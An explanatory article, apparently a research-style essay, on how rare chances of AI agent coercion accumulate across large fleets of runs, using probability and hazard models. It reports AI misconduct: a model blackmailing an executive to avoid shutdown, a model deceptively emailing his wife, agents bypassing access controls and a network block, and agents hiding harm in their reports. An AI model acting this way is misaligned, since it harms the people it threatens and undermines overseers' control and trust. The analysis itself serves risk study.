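# How Small Chances of Coercion Add Up Across Large AI Agent Deployments

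## Runs, decision points and coercive acts

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by sending email, running code or changing files. Most current agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In simulated tests, some of these models have threatened people to prevent their own shutdown. The chance of such a threat in ordinary work may be extremely small. But companies run agents a very large number of times, and even a very small chance can lead to regular threats if it is repeated often enough. How often they occur depends on how the small chances combine.

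In 2025, Anthropic described a test with fictional people in which its model Claude Opus 4 managed a company's email. The model read that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. It wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Anthropic knew of no comparable case in real use at the time. It thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur outside a test, but expected the risk of agents meeting similar situations to grow as companies deployed them more widely.

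If millions of such assistants were at work, nearly all of them would see only routine email, such as invoices and meeting requests. A few inboxes would contain a secret, and fewer still would also give the assistant some reason to use it. Even in those cases, the assistant may well do nothing wrong. The quantity to estimate is how many people would receive a threat on a given day.

### The units of the count

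Adding up the chances of coercion requires fixed units, and the field has few. Even the definition of an agent given above is one of several. It follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude as an agent, whose researchers note that there is no agreed definition.

A *run* is an agent's work on one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. If a manager asks the email assistant to clear the morning's messages, the run begins with that request and ends when the assistant finishes, gives up or hands the job back. A *decision point* is a step in a run at which the agent could take a coercive action. Many steps, such as opening a spreadsheet, give the agent no opportunity to threaten anybody, but writing to someone does.

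The *fleet* is all runs of the deployed agents in a stated period, such as one day, and *N* is the number of runs. The fleet consists of runs rather than installed programs, so an assistant that handles 30 tasks on Tuesday adds 30 runs to Tuesday's fleet.

The boundary between runs is partly a matter of convention. In its data on Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic distinguishes tool calls (single actions), turns (the work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop) and sessions (a whole exchange of several turns). An analyst could treat either a turn or a session as a run, so long as the rate and the count use the same unit. The typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so multiplying a chance per session by the number of turns would overstate the total roughly fourfold.

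### What counts as coercion

*Coercion* is an agent's use of a threat, such as to expose a secret, to make a person do or stop doing something. The agent makes some harm depend on the person's choice in order to influence that choice.

A veiled threat can be coercion. In a demonstration by Anthropic, an earlier Claude model did not directly mention the executive's affair. It told him that it had information that could affect him personally, and that the next seven minutes would determine what happened. This was coercion because the executive would have understood the threat. A threat counts even if the victim doesn't give in, but an agent that considers blackmail in its written reasoning and decides against it has not coerced anyone.

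Several kinds of unwelcome behaviour fall outside the definition. An agent that refuses to draft a misleading invoice only withholds its own help, whereas locking the company's files until somebody meets a demand would be coercive. An agent that warns of an expiring security certificate describes a harm that it will not cause. Persuasion involves no threat. Reporting a concern is the case most likely to cause confusion, because the same information can be used for a report or for blackmail. An assistant that tells the compliance officer about a suspicious payment is making a report, but it would be coercing the person who made the payment if it offered them its silence in return for something.

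Some harmful acts also fall outside this definition. In one of Anthropic's samples, the model emailed the executive's wife about the affair, deceptively presenting the message as an automated notice required by company policy. Its stated aim was to create a crisis that would keep the executive from carrying out the shutdown. The model made no threat or demand, so this was not coercion as defined here. A low rate of coercion therefore does not rule out a good deal of other misconduct.

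### Why the behaviour is a matter of probability

Unlike most ordinary software, a language model generally produces different outputs when given the same input twice. It generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the chosen token, to compute the next probabilities, so an unlikely word early on can lead to a quite different message.

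In the blackmail tests, the researchers gave each model the same prompt 100 times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o resorted to blackmail in 15 of the samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term *elicitation probability* for the chance that one fixed input produces a particular behaviour. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample the model many times on that input and take the fraction of outputs that show the behaviour.

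A developer can turn off the random draw so that the software always takes the most likely token, but a fleet would still be unpredictable because its inputs also vary. For example, nobody knows in advance which inboxes will contain evidence of an affair.

Four ideas from probability theory are enough to describe this. The *probability* of an event here means the share of occasions on which it happens in the long run. A fair die shows a six on about one throw in six. The *average* number of sixes per throw is therefore one-sixth, even though a single throw gives either one six or none. Similarly, an average of 0.3 coercive runs a day means about three in ten days.

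A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given another. For example, a passer-by is much more likely to be carrying an umbrella given heavy rain than given a dry day. Similarly, the email assistant could be far more likely to make a threat in some runs than in others. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 100,000 gives the assistant both a secret and a motive to use it, and that it makes a threat in one in ten of those runs and never otherwise. The average over all runs is then one in a million. A tester who deliberately builds the dangerous inbox will find a rate of one in ten, while an auditor who samples everyday work will find one in a million, if the auditor finds any threats at all. Both are correct, because the tester has measured the conditional probability and the auditor has measured the average over all runs.

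The *per-decision rate*, *h*, is the conditional probability of a coercive act at one decision point, given that none occurred earlier in the run. The *per-run rate*, *p*, is the probability that a run contains at least one coercive act, so a run in which the agent sends five threatening emails counts once.

The last of the four ideas is *independence*. Two events are independent when knowing the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other, as with successive tosses of a coin. It is much less clear whether two runs of an AI agent are independent, since a faulty update or a widely circulated fraudulent email could affect both.

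### Three different questions

Independence matters more for some questions than for others, and a pair of office workers will show why. Ana and Ben are each late one day in 20. In one version of the story they live in different towns and their delays have nothing to do with each other. In the other they take the same train, and are late exactly when it is. Over 400 working days, the average figures are:

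| | Unrelated journeys | Same train |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrivals, counting both people | 40 | 40 |
| Days with at least one person late | 39 | 20 |
| Days with both people late | 1 | 20 |

The total number of late arrivals is the same in both versions. Sharing a train nearly halves the number of days with at least one late arrival and multiplies the number of days when everyone is late by 20.

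For a fleet, the first row corresponds to the *expected count*, the average number of runs with coercion in the period. The second corresponds to the *at-least-one probability*, the chance that the period contains one or more such runs. The third is the chance of many at once, such as several hundred threats in one afternoon. These quantities are often confused in discussions of AI risk, which can lead to mistakes. For example, if all 3,650 of a year's coercive runs happen on one day, a threat on any given day is very unlikely, but the average of ten a day could make one seem nearly certain.

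The right figure depends on the purpose. Someone estimating the number of victims over several years needs the expected count. A company that has promised its customers that coercion will never happen should look at the probability of at least one coercive act. Someone staffing a response team needs to know how many acts to expect on a bad day.

### How much AI is at work

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives that number without a time period, while *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) specifies monthly users. The time period matters because a person who opens an app once in October counts towards the monthly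 figure but only one of the weekly figures.

Most of these people may not be using agents. CTV News reported that the more than 1 billion users OpenAI announced in July covered all its products, mainly ChatGPT but also the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work, which can operate other applications. Codex and ChatGPT Work had over 35 million weekly users in September, according to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

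ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, a figure OpenAI confirmed and TechRound reported. That figure has probably grown faster than the number of users, since OpenAI found in 2026 that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Google publishes its traffic in tokens instead. Rijo reports that Google's API, through which customers' own software calls the model, handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Converting that into a number of tasks requires knowing how many tokens a task uses.

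Messages differ from agent runs. A chatbot may answer a prompt with a single paragraph, while Claude Code takes about ten actions per prompt on average and sometimes more than 100. One person can also have several runs going at once, which OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) describes as increasingly common. Runs are the unit that matters here, but they are hard to count even for the companies that run the systems. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it analyses single tool calls for API customers instead.

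### A running example

Real counts of runs are hard to find, so a hypothetical fleet makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the fleet completes 10 million runs a day, with 100 decision points in each run and a per-decision rate *h* of one in 100 million. These figures are not estimates of any real system.

A fleet that makes 10 million runs a day is plausible for one large company. OpenAI's two agent products have 35 million weekly users, who would reach that total if each started two runs a week.

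The figure of 100 decision points per run is harder to assess. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions (four turns of about ten actions each), and most of a coding agent's actions, such as reading files and running commands, give it no opportunity to threaten anyone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from API customers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer. So 100 is probably too high for a coding agent, but it could be about right, or too low, for an agent that spends its whole run corresponding with people.

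The rate of one in 100 million is not based on any measurement. At that rate, an observer who watched one decision every second would wait about three years, on average, to see a coercive act. But the fleet passes through a billion decision points a day, so it would commit about ten coercive acts daily. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of work by Jones and colleagues, contrasts pre-deployment evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day.

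The simplest form of the example also assumes that *h* is the same at every decision point and that all runs are independent. Neither assumption is realistic. The first fails for the email assistant, because all of its risk lay in the one run in 100,000 where a secret and a motive were both present.

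## Multiplying a small rate by a large number of runs

If every decision point carries the same small chance of coercion, a few steps of arithmetic give the total for the whole fleet. Most of the steps hold under very general conditions, but one holds only if the runs are independent.

### From one decision to one run

The easiest way to find the chance that a run contains coercion is to find the chance that it contains none. At the first decision point, the agent has a chance of 1 − *h* of doing nothing coercive. If it gets past that point, it has the same chance at the next one. A run with *k* decision points stays clean only if the agent gets past all of them, and the probability of that is 1 − *h* multiplied by itself *k* times. The per-run rate is what remains:

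*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ

In the running example, *h* is 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) and *k* is 100, so *p* is 0.0000009999995, or about one in a million. Multiplying *k* by *h* is easier and gives almost the same answer. The product is slightly too high because it adds the full *h* for every decision point, even though a run that goes wrong at the third point cannot go wrong for the first time at the sixtieth. The error here is about one part in two million, and it matters only when *kh* is no longer small. With an *h* of 1% and 100 decision points, *kh* is 100%, but the true per-run rate is 63%.

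This formula does not require the decisions to be independent, because *h* is already conditional on no earlier coercion in the run. A course text from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) poses a similar problem about a program that, if it has not already crashed, crashes at the end of each hour with a fixed probability. The formula does require *h* to be the same at every decision point, which may not hold if, for instance, the agent discovers a secret halfway through.

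### The expected count

If each run scores 1 when it contains coercion and 0 when it doesn't, the number of affected runs is the sum of the scores. A run scores 1 with probability *p*, so its average score is *p*. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, a rule called *linearity of expectation*, so the expected number of affected runs among *N* runs is *Np*. In the running example, 10 million runs a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of coercion, give an expected ten affected runs a day.

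Linearity of expectation holds even when the runs are not independent. Slides from the University of Washington illustrate this with 100 letters that land in 100 addressed envelopes at random. Each letter has a one in 100 chance of being in its own envelope, so on average one letter is. The letters are not independent, since with only two, either both are in the right envelope or neither is, but the average is still one. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare video makes the same point with coins, half of which land heads on average even if they are glued together.

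The same multiplication explains why astonishing coincidences are common. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, quoted on the website Coincider, consider a coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day. In a population of 250 million, they expect 250 such coincidences a day and close to 100,000 a year.

### The chance of at least one

The expected number of affected runs per day is also an upper limit on the probability of at least one affected run that day. Each day with any coercion has at least one affected run, so the share of such days cannot exceed the average number of affected runs per day. This limit also holds when runs are not independent.

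The MIT lecturer applies the ceiling to nuclear power. If a reactor could melt down in 100 ways, each with a chance of one in a million, the chance of a meltdown is at most one in 10,000. With 100 such reactors, the chance that at least one melts down is at most one in 100. The same two steps apply to AI agents, first from single decisions to a run and then from single runs to a fleet.

Safety analysts can also start with an acceptable total risk and divide it among the possible causes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It limits the chance of harm without human malice to one in 20,000, and allots half to mistakes and half to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. If each risk stays within its half, the total stays within the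 limit, whether or not the two kinds of harm tend to occur together.

For the running example the ceiling is no help, because the expected count is ten and no probability can exceed one. A useful figure requires independence. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them contains coercion is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, so the at-least-one probability is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ

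where e is a constant, about 2.718. The approximation works because 1 − *p* is very close to e⁻ᵖ when *p* is small, and multiplying *N* copies of e⁻ᵖ together gives e⁻ᴺᵖ. With an expected count of ten, the chance of a day without coercion is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. The chance of at least one affected run is therefore 99.995%, and the fleet would have a clean day about once in 60 years. Independence also limits how far the daily count strays from its average. On about 96% of days it would be between 4 and 16, and it would reach 20 only about once in 290 days.

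A more general version of the formula allows runs to have different rates. Jones and colleagues give each query to a model its own elicitation probability and multiply together the chances that each query produces nothing harmful. In their experiments, the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

The chance of at least one event can be much lower when events are not independent, as it was for the office workers who shared a train. The MIT lecturer imagines 1,000 possible causes of a meltdown, each with a one in 100 chance of occurring, so an average of ten would be expected to occur. A meltdown is almost certain if the causes are independent, but has only a one in 100 chance if they always occur together. AI agents could be closer to either case, depending on how much of their risk comes from shared triggers.

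### Where rare becomes expected

The table shows the expected number of affected runs for a range of per-run rates and fleet sizes. Bold cells have *Np* = 1.

| Per-run rate (*p*) | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 1 million runs | 10 million runs | 100 million runs | 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | **1** |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | **1** | 10 |
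| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | **1** | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) | 0.01 | 0.1 | **1** | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 0.1 | **1** | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | **1** | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

The at-least-one probability depends almost entirely on the product *Np*, so a single short table covers every cell, provided the runs are independent:

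| Expected count (*Np*) | Chance of at least one affected run |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| **1** | **63%** |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The bold cells show where an average of one run per period involves coercion. At that average, 37% of periods have no affected runs, 37% have exactly one and 26% have more. Coercion in any given period is unlikely in the cells above and to the left of the bold ones, and likely in those below and to the right.

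If developers make an agent ten times less likely to coerce anyone while its use grows tenfold, the number of coercive runs stays the same. An agent that was tolerable in a trial with 10,000 runs a day may be a serious problem at 100 million runs a day, even if its behaviour has not changed.

### Common errors

People often misread *Np* as a probability. In the running example, that would mean a 1,000% chance of coercion, which is clearly impossible. The mistake is harder to notice when *Np* is smaller. An expected count of 1 can look like certainty, but the chance of at least one case is 63%, and an expected count of 0.5 gives a chance of 39%. Below about 0.1, the expected count and the probability are nearly equal, so treating them as the same causes little error.

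The opposite mistake is to use the at-least-one probability to measure how much harm occurs. Suppose a developer with a fleet that does 10 million runs a day cuts the per-run rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million. The expected number of runs containing threats falls from 100 a day to ten, but the at-least-one probability barely changes, from practically 100% to 99.995%.

Analysts can also count decisions twice. The per-run rate already covers all 100 decision points in a run, so they should multiply it by the number of runs. Multiplying it by the fleet's billion daily decision points gives 1,000 affected runs a day, a hundred times too many. Multiplying the billion decision points by the per-decision rate gives the correct figure of ten.

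Incident records can also lead to double counting. A single run may produce several victims, complaints and news articles, and an analyst who counts those will overstate the per-run rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and exposures involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, avoids this by counting its own records instead of articles or victims. The total still depends on which records qualify. The catalogue has 487 records, but the system itself acted in only 380 of them, and only 336 of those 380 concern generative AI.

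When a fleet mixes different kinds of agents, the average rate has to weight each kind by its share of the runs. Suppose 9 million of the 10 million daily runs are coding tasks with a per-run rate of one in 100 million, and the other million are email tasks with a rate of one in 100,000. The coding runs add 0.09 to the expected daily count and the email runs add 10, for a total of about 10. Multiplying the plain average of the two rates by 10 million gives 50, about five times too many.

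Even a correct average rate becomes outdated when the mix of tasks changes. If 2 million runs a day shift from coding to email, the expected count triples to about 30 even though the total number of runs stays the same, and an analyst using the old average would still predict ten.

### How far to trust the estimate

The best argument for this calculation is that people have little feel for rates this small. One in a million sounds negligible, but across ten million runs a day it means ten affected runs daily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that with potentially more than a billion users running agents at the same time, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures. The expected count is also hard to dispute mathematically, since it depends only on the number of runs and their average rate.

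A rough rate is often enough, because neighbouring cells in the large table differ by a factor of ten. For some kinds of misbehaviour, developers can already forecast rates more closely than that. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with older OpenAI models and had newer models write the next reply. They compared how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies and in real use of the newer models. Across three releases, the forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rates. A fivefold error would put the running example between two and 50 affected runs a day.

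This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from chat replies. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better where rates had changed substantially. The study could also reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about three in 100,000 conversations, which is 30 times the per-run rate in the running example.

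Each input can spoil the estimate:

- **The number of decision points.** With ten per run instead of 100, the expected count falls from ten a day to one, and the at-least-one probability to 63%.

- **The number of runs.** Runs are hard to count, and a figure that is twice too high doubles the expected count.

- **The rate itself.** The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. A miss of that size would turn ten coercive runs a day into about 210. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

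- **The size of the test.** Very rare behaviour may not show up in testing at all. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, its chance of appearing is under 10%. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a one-in-a-billion rate to within about 10% by plain sampling takes roughly 100 billion runs. The fleet in the running example would need 27 years to complete that many.

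- **Changes over time.** For the typical kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this, but either way a rate from March may be wrong by June.

- **Detection.** An operator can count only the cases that somebody notices, and agents' own reports are a poor guide. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which recreates reported agent failures in simulation, found that Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. For GPT-5.6-luna the figure was 18 of 49. If coercive agents were as unforthcoming as Gemini 3.5 Flash, an operator who relied on their final messages would find about four of the ten affected runs each day.

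## Repeated decisions within a single run

The formula for the per-run rate uses the same chance of coercion at every decision point, but that chance can rise or fall during a run as the agent's situation changes. The email assistant knows no secrets when it opens the first message. Fifty messages later, it may be routinely filing invoices, or it may have read about the affair and had three requests refused. Statisticians call the per-decision rate *h* a *hazard*, the chance of failure at each step given no failure so far.

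To allow for this, let *h*ₜ be the value of *h* at decision point *t*. The per-run rate becomes

*p* = 1 − ∏(1 − *h*ₜ)

where ∏ stands for the product over all the decision points in the run. When every *h*ₜ is tiny, *p* is almost exactly their sum. It then makes no difference whether the risk comes early or late, so long as the total is the same.

### Chances that rise or fall

In the running example, the 100 chances add up to one in a million. They could do so with a constant *h* of 10⁻⁸. They could also do so if the agent is most dangerous before it settles on a harmless course, with an *h* of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ at the first ten decision points and 10⁻⁹ at the other 90. Or the risk could rise as the agent runs into obstacles, with 10⁻⁹ at the first 90 points and 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ from then on. All three patterns give ten affected runs a day, but they respond very differently to a change in the length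 of runs:

| Affected runs a day | 50 decision points | 100 decision points | 200 decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant *h* | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Falling *h* | 9.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Rising *h* | 0.5 | 10 | 101 |

Short tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of affected runs. The true figure is ten a day whether *h* falls or rises. A tester who watched only the first ten decision points, and assumed that the rate stayed the same afterwards, would predict about 91 a day if *h* falls and one if it rises.

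The risk over a very long run depends on whether the chance of a violation at each opportunity fades toward zero. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent's chance of breaking a safety rule never drops below some minimum ε > 0 before the first violation, the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Under that condition, a violation is certain in an endless run.

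A violation is not inevitable if its chance falls fast enough from one decision to the next. If the chance starts at 1% and halves at each decision, the total chance of a violation never exceeds 2%. If it falls more slowly, to a half of 1% at the second decision, a third of 1% at the third and so on, a violation is certain in an endless run. But the agent would need about 10³⁰ decisions to reach a 50% chance of one, so that certainty may matter little for a run of 100 steps.

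### The same average in three fleets

So far, every run has carried the same risk. The total also depends on how the risk is spread across runs. Suppose the chance of a coercive act still averages one in 100 million over all the fleet's decision points, counting those that come after an earlier act in the same run. With a billion decision points a day, the expected number of acts is ten a day however the risk is spread. The number of affected runs is another matter:

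| | Equal risk in every run | One run in a million has *h* = 0.01 | One run in 100 million coerces at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected acts a day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected affected runs a day | 10 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Average acts per affected run | 1 | 1.6 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one affected run in a day | 99.995% | 99.8% | 9.5% |

In the middle column, ten runs a day are dangerous and the rest are safe. A dangerous run contains one act on average, but some contain several and others none, so each has a 63% chance of containing at least one. That gives an average of 6.3 affected runs a day. In the last column, a dangerous run occurs about once every ten days, and the agent makes a threat at all 100 decision points. The bottom row assumes that runs are independent of each other.

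If the average chance of coercion per decision is fixed, clustering can only reduce the number of affected runs. The maximum is the number of decision points multiplied by that average, or ten affected runs a day. The minimum is a hundredth of that, because no run can contain more than 100 acts. An analyst who knows the true average but not how the acts cluster can therefore use the maximum without underestimating the number of affected runs. The harm per run is harder to bound, because 100 threats in one run could all go to the same executive or to 100 different people.

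The middle column also shows the chance of a first act of coercion falling from 10⁻⁸ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ by the hundredth decision point, among runs with no coercion so far, even though no individual run becomes safer. Agents in the dangerous runs tend to coerce someone early, so dangerous runs make up a shrinking share of those that remain. An observer who saw only the fleet's averages could mistake this change in the mix of runs for a change in the agents' behaviour.

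It is unclear which of these patterns coercion follows. The evidence on how risk changes during a run concerns other failures, such as unfinished tasks, broken rules and unauthorised actions. It can show how much a hazard may change, but it does not measure the rate of coercion.

### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest account of failure during long tasks is that the hazard stays constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this to explain data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had given agents tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a human needs, and estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

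In Ord's model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, however long it has already worked, with task length measured by the time a human would need. The agent's time horizon is therefore a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

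The constant rate also implies that the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, a larger gap than a constant rate would produce.

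In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard falls during a task if a parameter *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, a *k* of 0.6 implies that it completes about 20% of four-hour tasks and 74% of 15-minute tasks. A constant hazard would imply 6% and 84%.

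But these curves compare different tasks, so they have the same weakness as the fleet averages above. Ord noted in 2025 that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the combined curve will show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the stronger result that a success curve of either of the two standard shapes, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within every task.

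Zhao's remedy is to run the same task twice. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both succeed should equal the chance of success on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a run, the agent should be less likely to succeed at the two-hour task than at both one-hour runs. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For all five of the most capable models in the older data release, the results suggested a rising hazard.

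The second finding is fragile because it disappeared in the newer release when Zhao kept only tasks with timed human attempts. The method also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Long tasks may be harder for agents than one would expect from the time humans take. Zhao's analysis weakens the case for a falling hazard more than it supports a rising one.

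Even a settled answer would be weak evidence about coercion. An agent can fail a task without threatening anyone, and it may be most likely to threaten someone when it is about to fail. Coercion is also far rarer than task failure. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, yet their estimates of the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable differ by a factor of 20. Failures that occur once in a million runs are much further out on the curve.

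### What happens after an obstacle

The clearest evidence that risk can jump during a run comes from agents that meet ordinary errors. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address. They then arranged for the file to be missing, access to be denied, or the website to refuse repeated requests. Nothing in the set-up was malicious. They tested nine models in five harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and ran the same requests without errors for comparison.

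Of 2,000 runs with errors, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity, such as bypassing an access control or searching through private files. Jha and colleagues also grouped the results by model, harness and type of behaviour, and report such actions in 164 of 208 combinations in one count and 173 of 221 in another, about 78% in each. The share of runs affected varied with the kind of obstacle, from 11% when software was missing to 92% when a website limited the number of requests.

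The step-by-step rates are closer to a hazard. Runs with errors had 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000, about 160 times the rate of 0.41 in successful runs without errors. The ratio is rough because the lower figure is based on only three flagged actions in 406 runs, but even a much smaller increase would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* in the running example is 10⁻⁸ in normal conditions and 160 times higher after an obstacle, and that 1% of decision points follow an obstacle. The expected number of affected runs then rises from ten a day to about 26, and more than half of the risk comes from that 1% of decision points.

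One unsafe step often led to another. In one run, a website refused an agent's requests for a dataset. The agent tried web archives and a proxy, listed the site's hidden pages, and found the owner's résumé with an email address. It then used the test's simulated email tool to send the owner an unsolicited request for the data, before searching the owner's GitHub account. Affected runs contained two unsafe behaviours on average.

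Stopping every run after five steps would have prevented half of the meltdowns, and stopping after ten would have prevented only a fifth, so most meltdowns started early. This doesn't prove that the hazard fell later, because many runs had already ended by then. The figures fit a sudden rise in hazard at the obstacle better than a slow build-up over the whole run.

Pressure to continue seems to make unsafe behaviour more common. In a small pilot, Jha and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 40 times normally and 40 times in a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal. They counted 39 unsafe behaviours in the normal runs and 52 in the goal-mode runs. In one case, the agent had stopped and noted a network block, but the goal mode made it continue, and it then found a way around the block.

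None of the 13 types of behaviour in the study involves threatening anyone. The closest is contacting outsiders without permission, which is very different from blackmailing them. An agent that breaks into a file to finish its task might still never threaten a person.

### Long histories and earlier mistakes

The risk can also grow because the run gets longer, even if the agent meets no obstacle. Shen and colleagues tested whether agents still follow a safety rule that the user gave much earlier. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, unrelated conversation, the user asks it to continue with the inbox but does not repeat the rule.

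In this situation, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. The rate was 1.0% when the conversation was short or the user repeated the rule. In 11.5% of cases, the model broke the old rule but followed it in a matching run where the user had just restated it. An agent could likewise stop following a ban on threats that appears once at the start of a long run, although Shen and colleagues did not test such a rule.

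An agent's own mistakes can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up values and keep a running total over many turns. Errors in the record of earlier turns made further errors more likely, and models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the most recent turns. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. A first coercive act might likewise make a second more likely, which would increase the number of acts without changing the per-run rate.

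### Several hazards in one run

A real inbox can present more than one problem at a time. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps. They ran each task in a clean version, with one hazard at a time, and with all the applicable hazards together, usually four. In this study a hazard is a feature of the surroundings, such as:

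- a message from someone the user knows, asking the agent to change the task
- a planted instruction in a record that the agent reads
- a request that requires an app outside the task
- an error that leaves it unclear whether an action succeeded.

The share of runs with collateral damage, meaning irreversible effects outside the task, rose from 1.5% in the clean version to 20.0% with the hazards combined. The request involving another app produced collateral damage in 25.2% of runs as the only hazard, so combining the hazards did not cause most of the increase.

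Some evidence suggests that hazards interact. Of the failures flagged in the combined runs, 18.9% did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Lia and Dipta treat this as an upper limit. Whether an agent fails can vary by chance between attempts, so some of these failures might have appeared in the single-hazard runs with more attempts.

Under the product formula, which assumes that the hazards remove successes independently, the models would have completed an average of 21.4% of tasks in the combined version. They completed an average of 31.3%, and all 16 models did better than the formula predicts. The hazards often caused failures on the same tasks, much as coercive acts in the fleet example can occur in the same runs. The separate losses add up to 67.3 percentage points, but the combined loss was 38.2.

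A hazard also can't affect an agent until the agent encounters it. In the combined runs, agents read the message from the user's acquaintance 77% of the time, and followed it in 46% of the runs where they read it. Similarly, the chance that the email assistant blackmails someone over a secret in its inbox is zero until it opens the message containing the secret, and may then be much higher for the rest of the run.

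### How runs end

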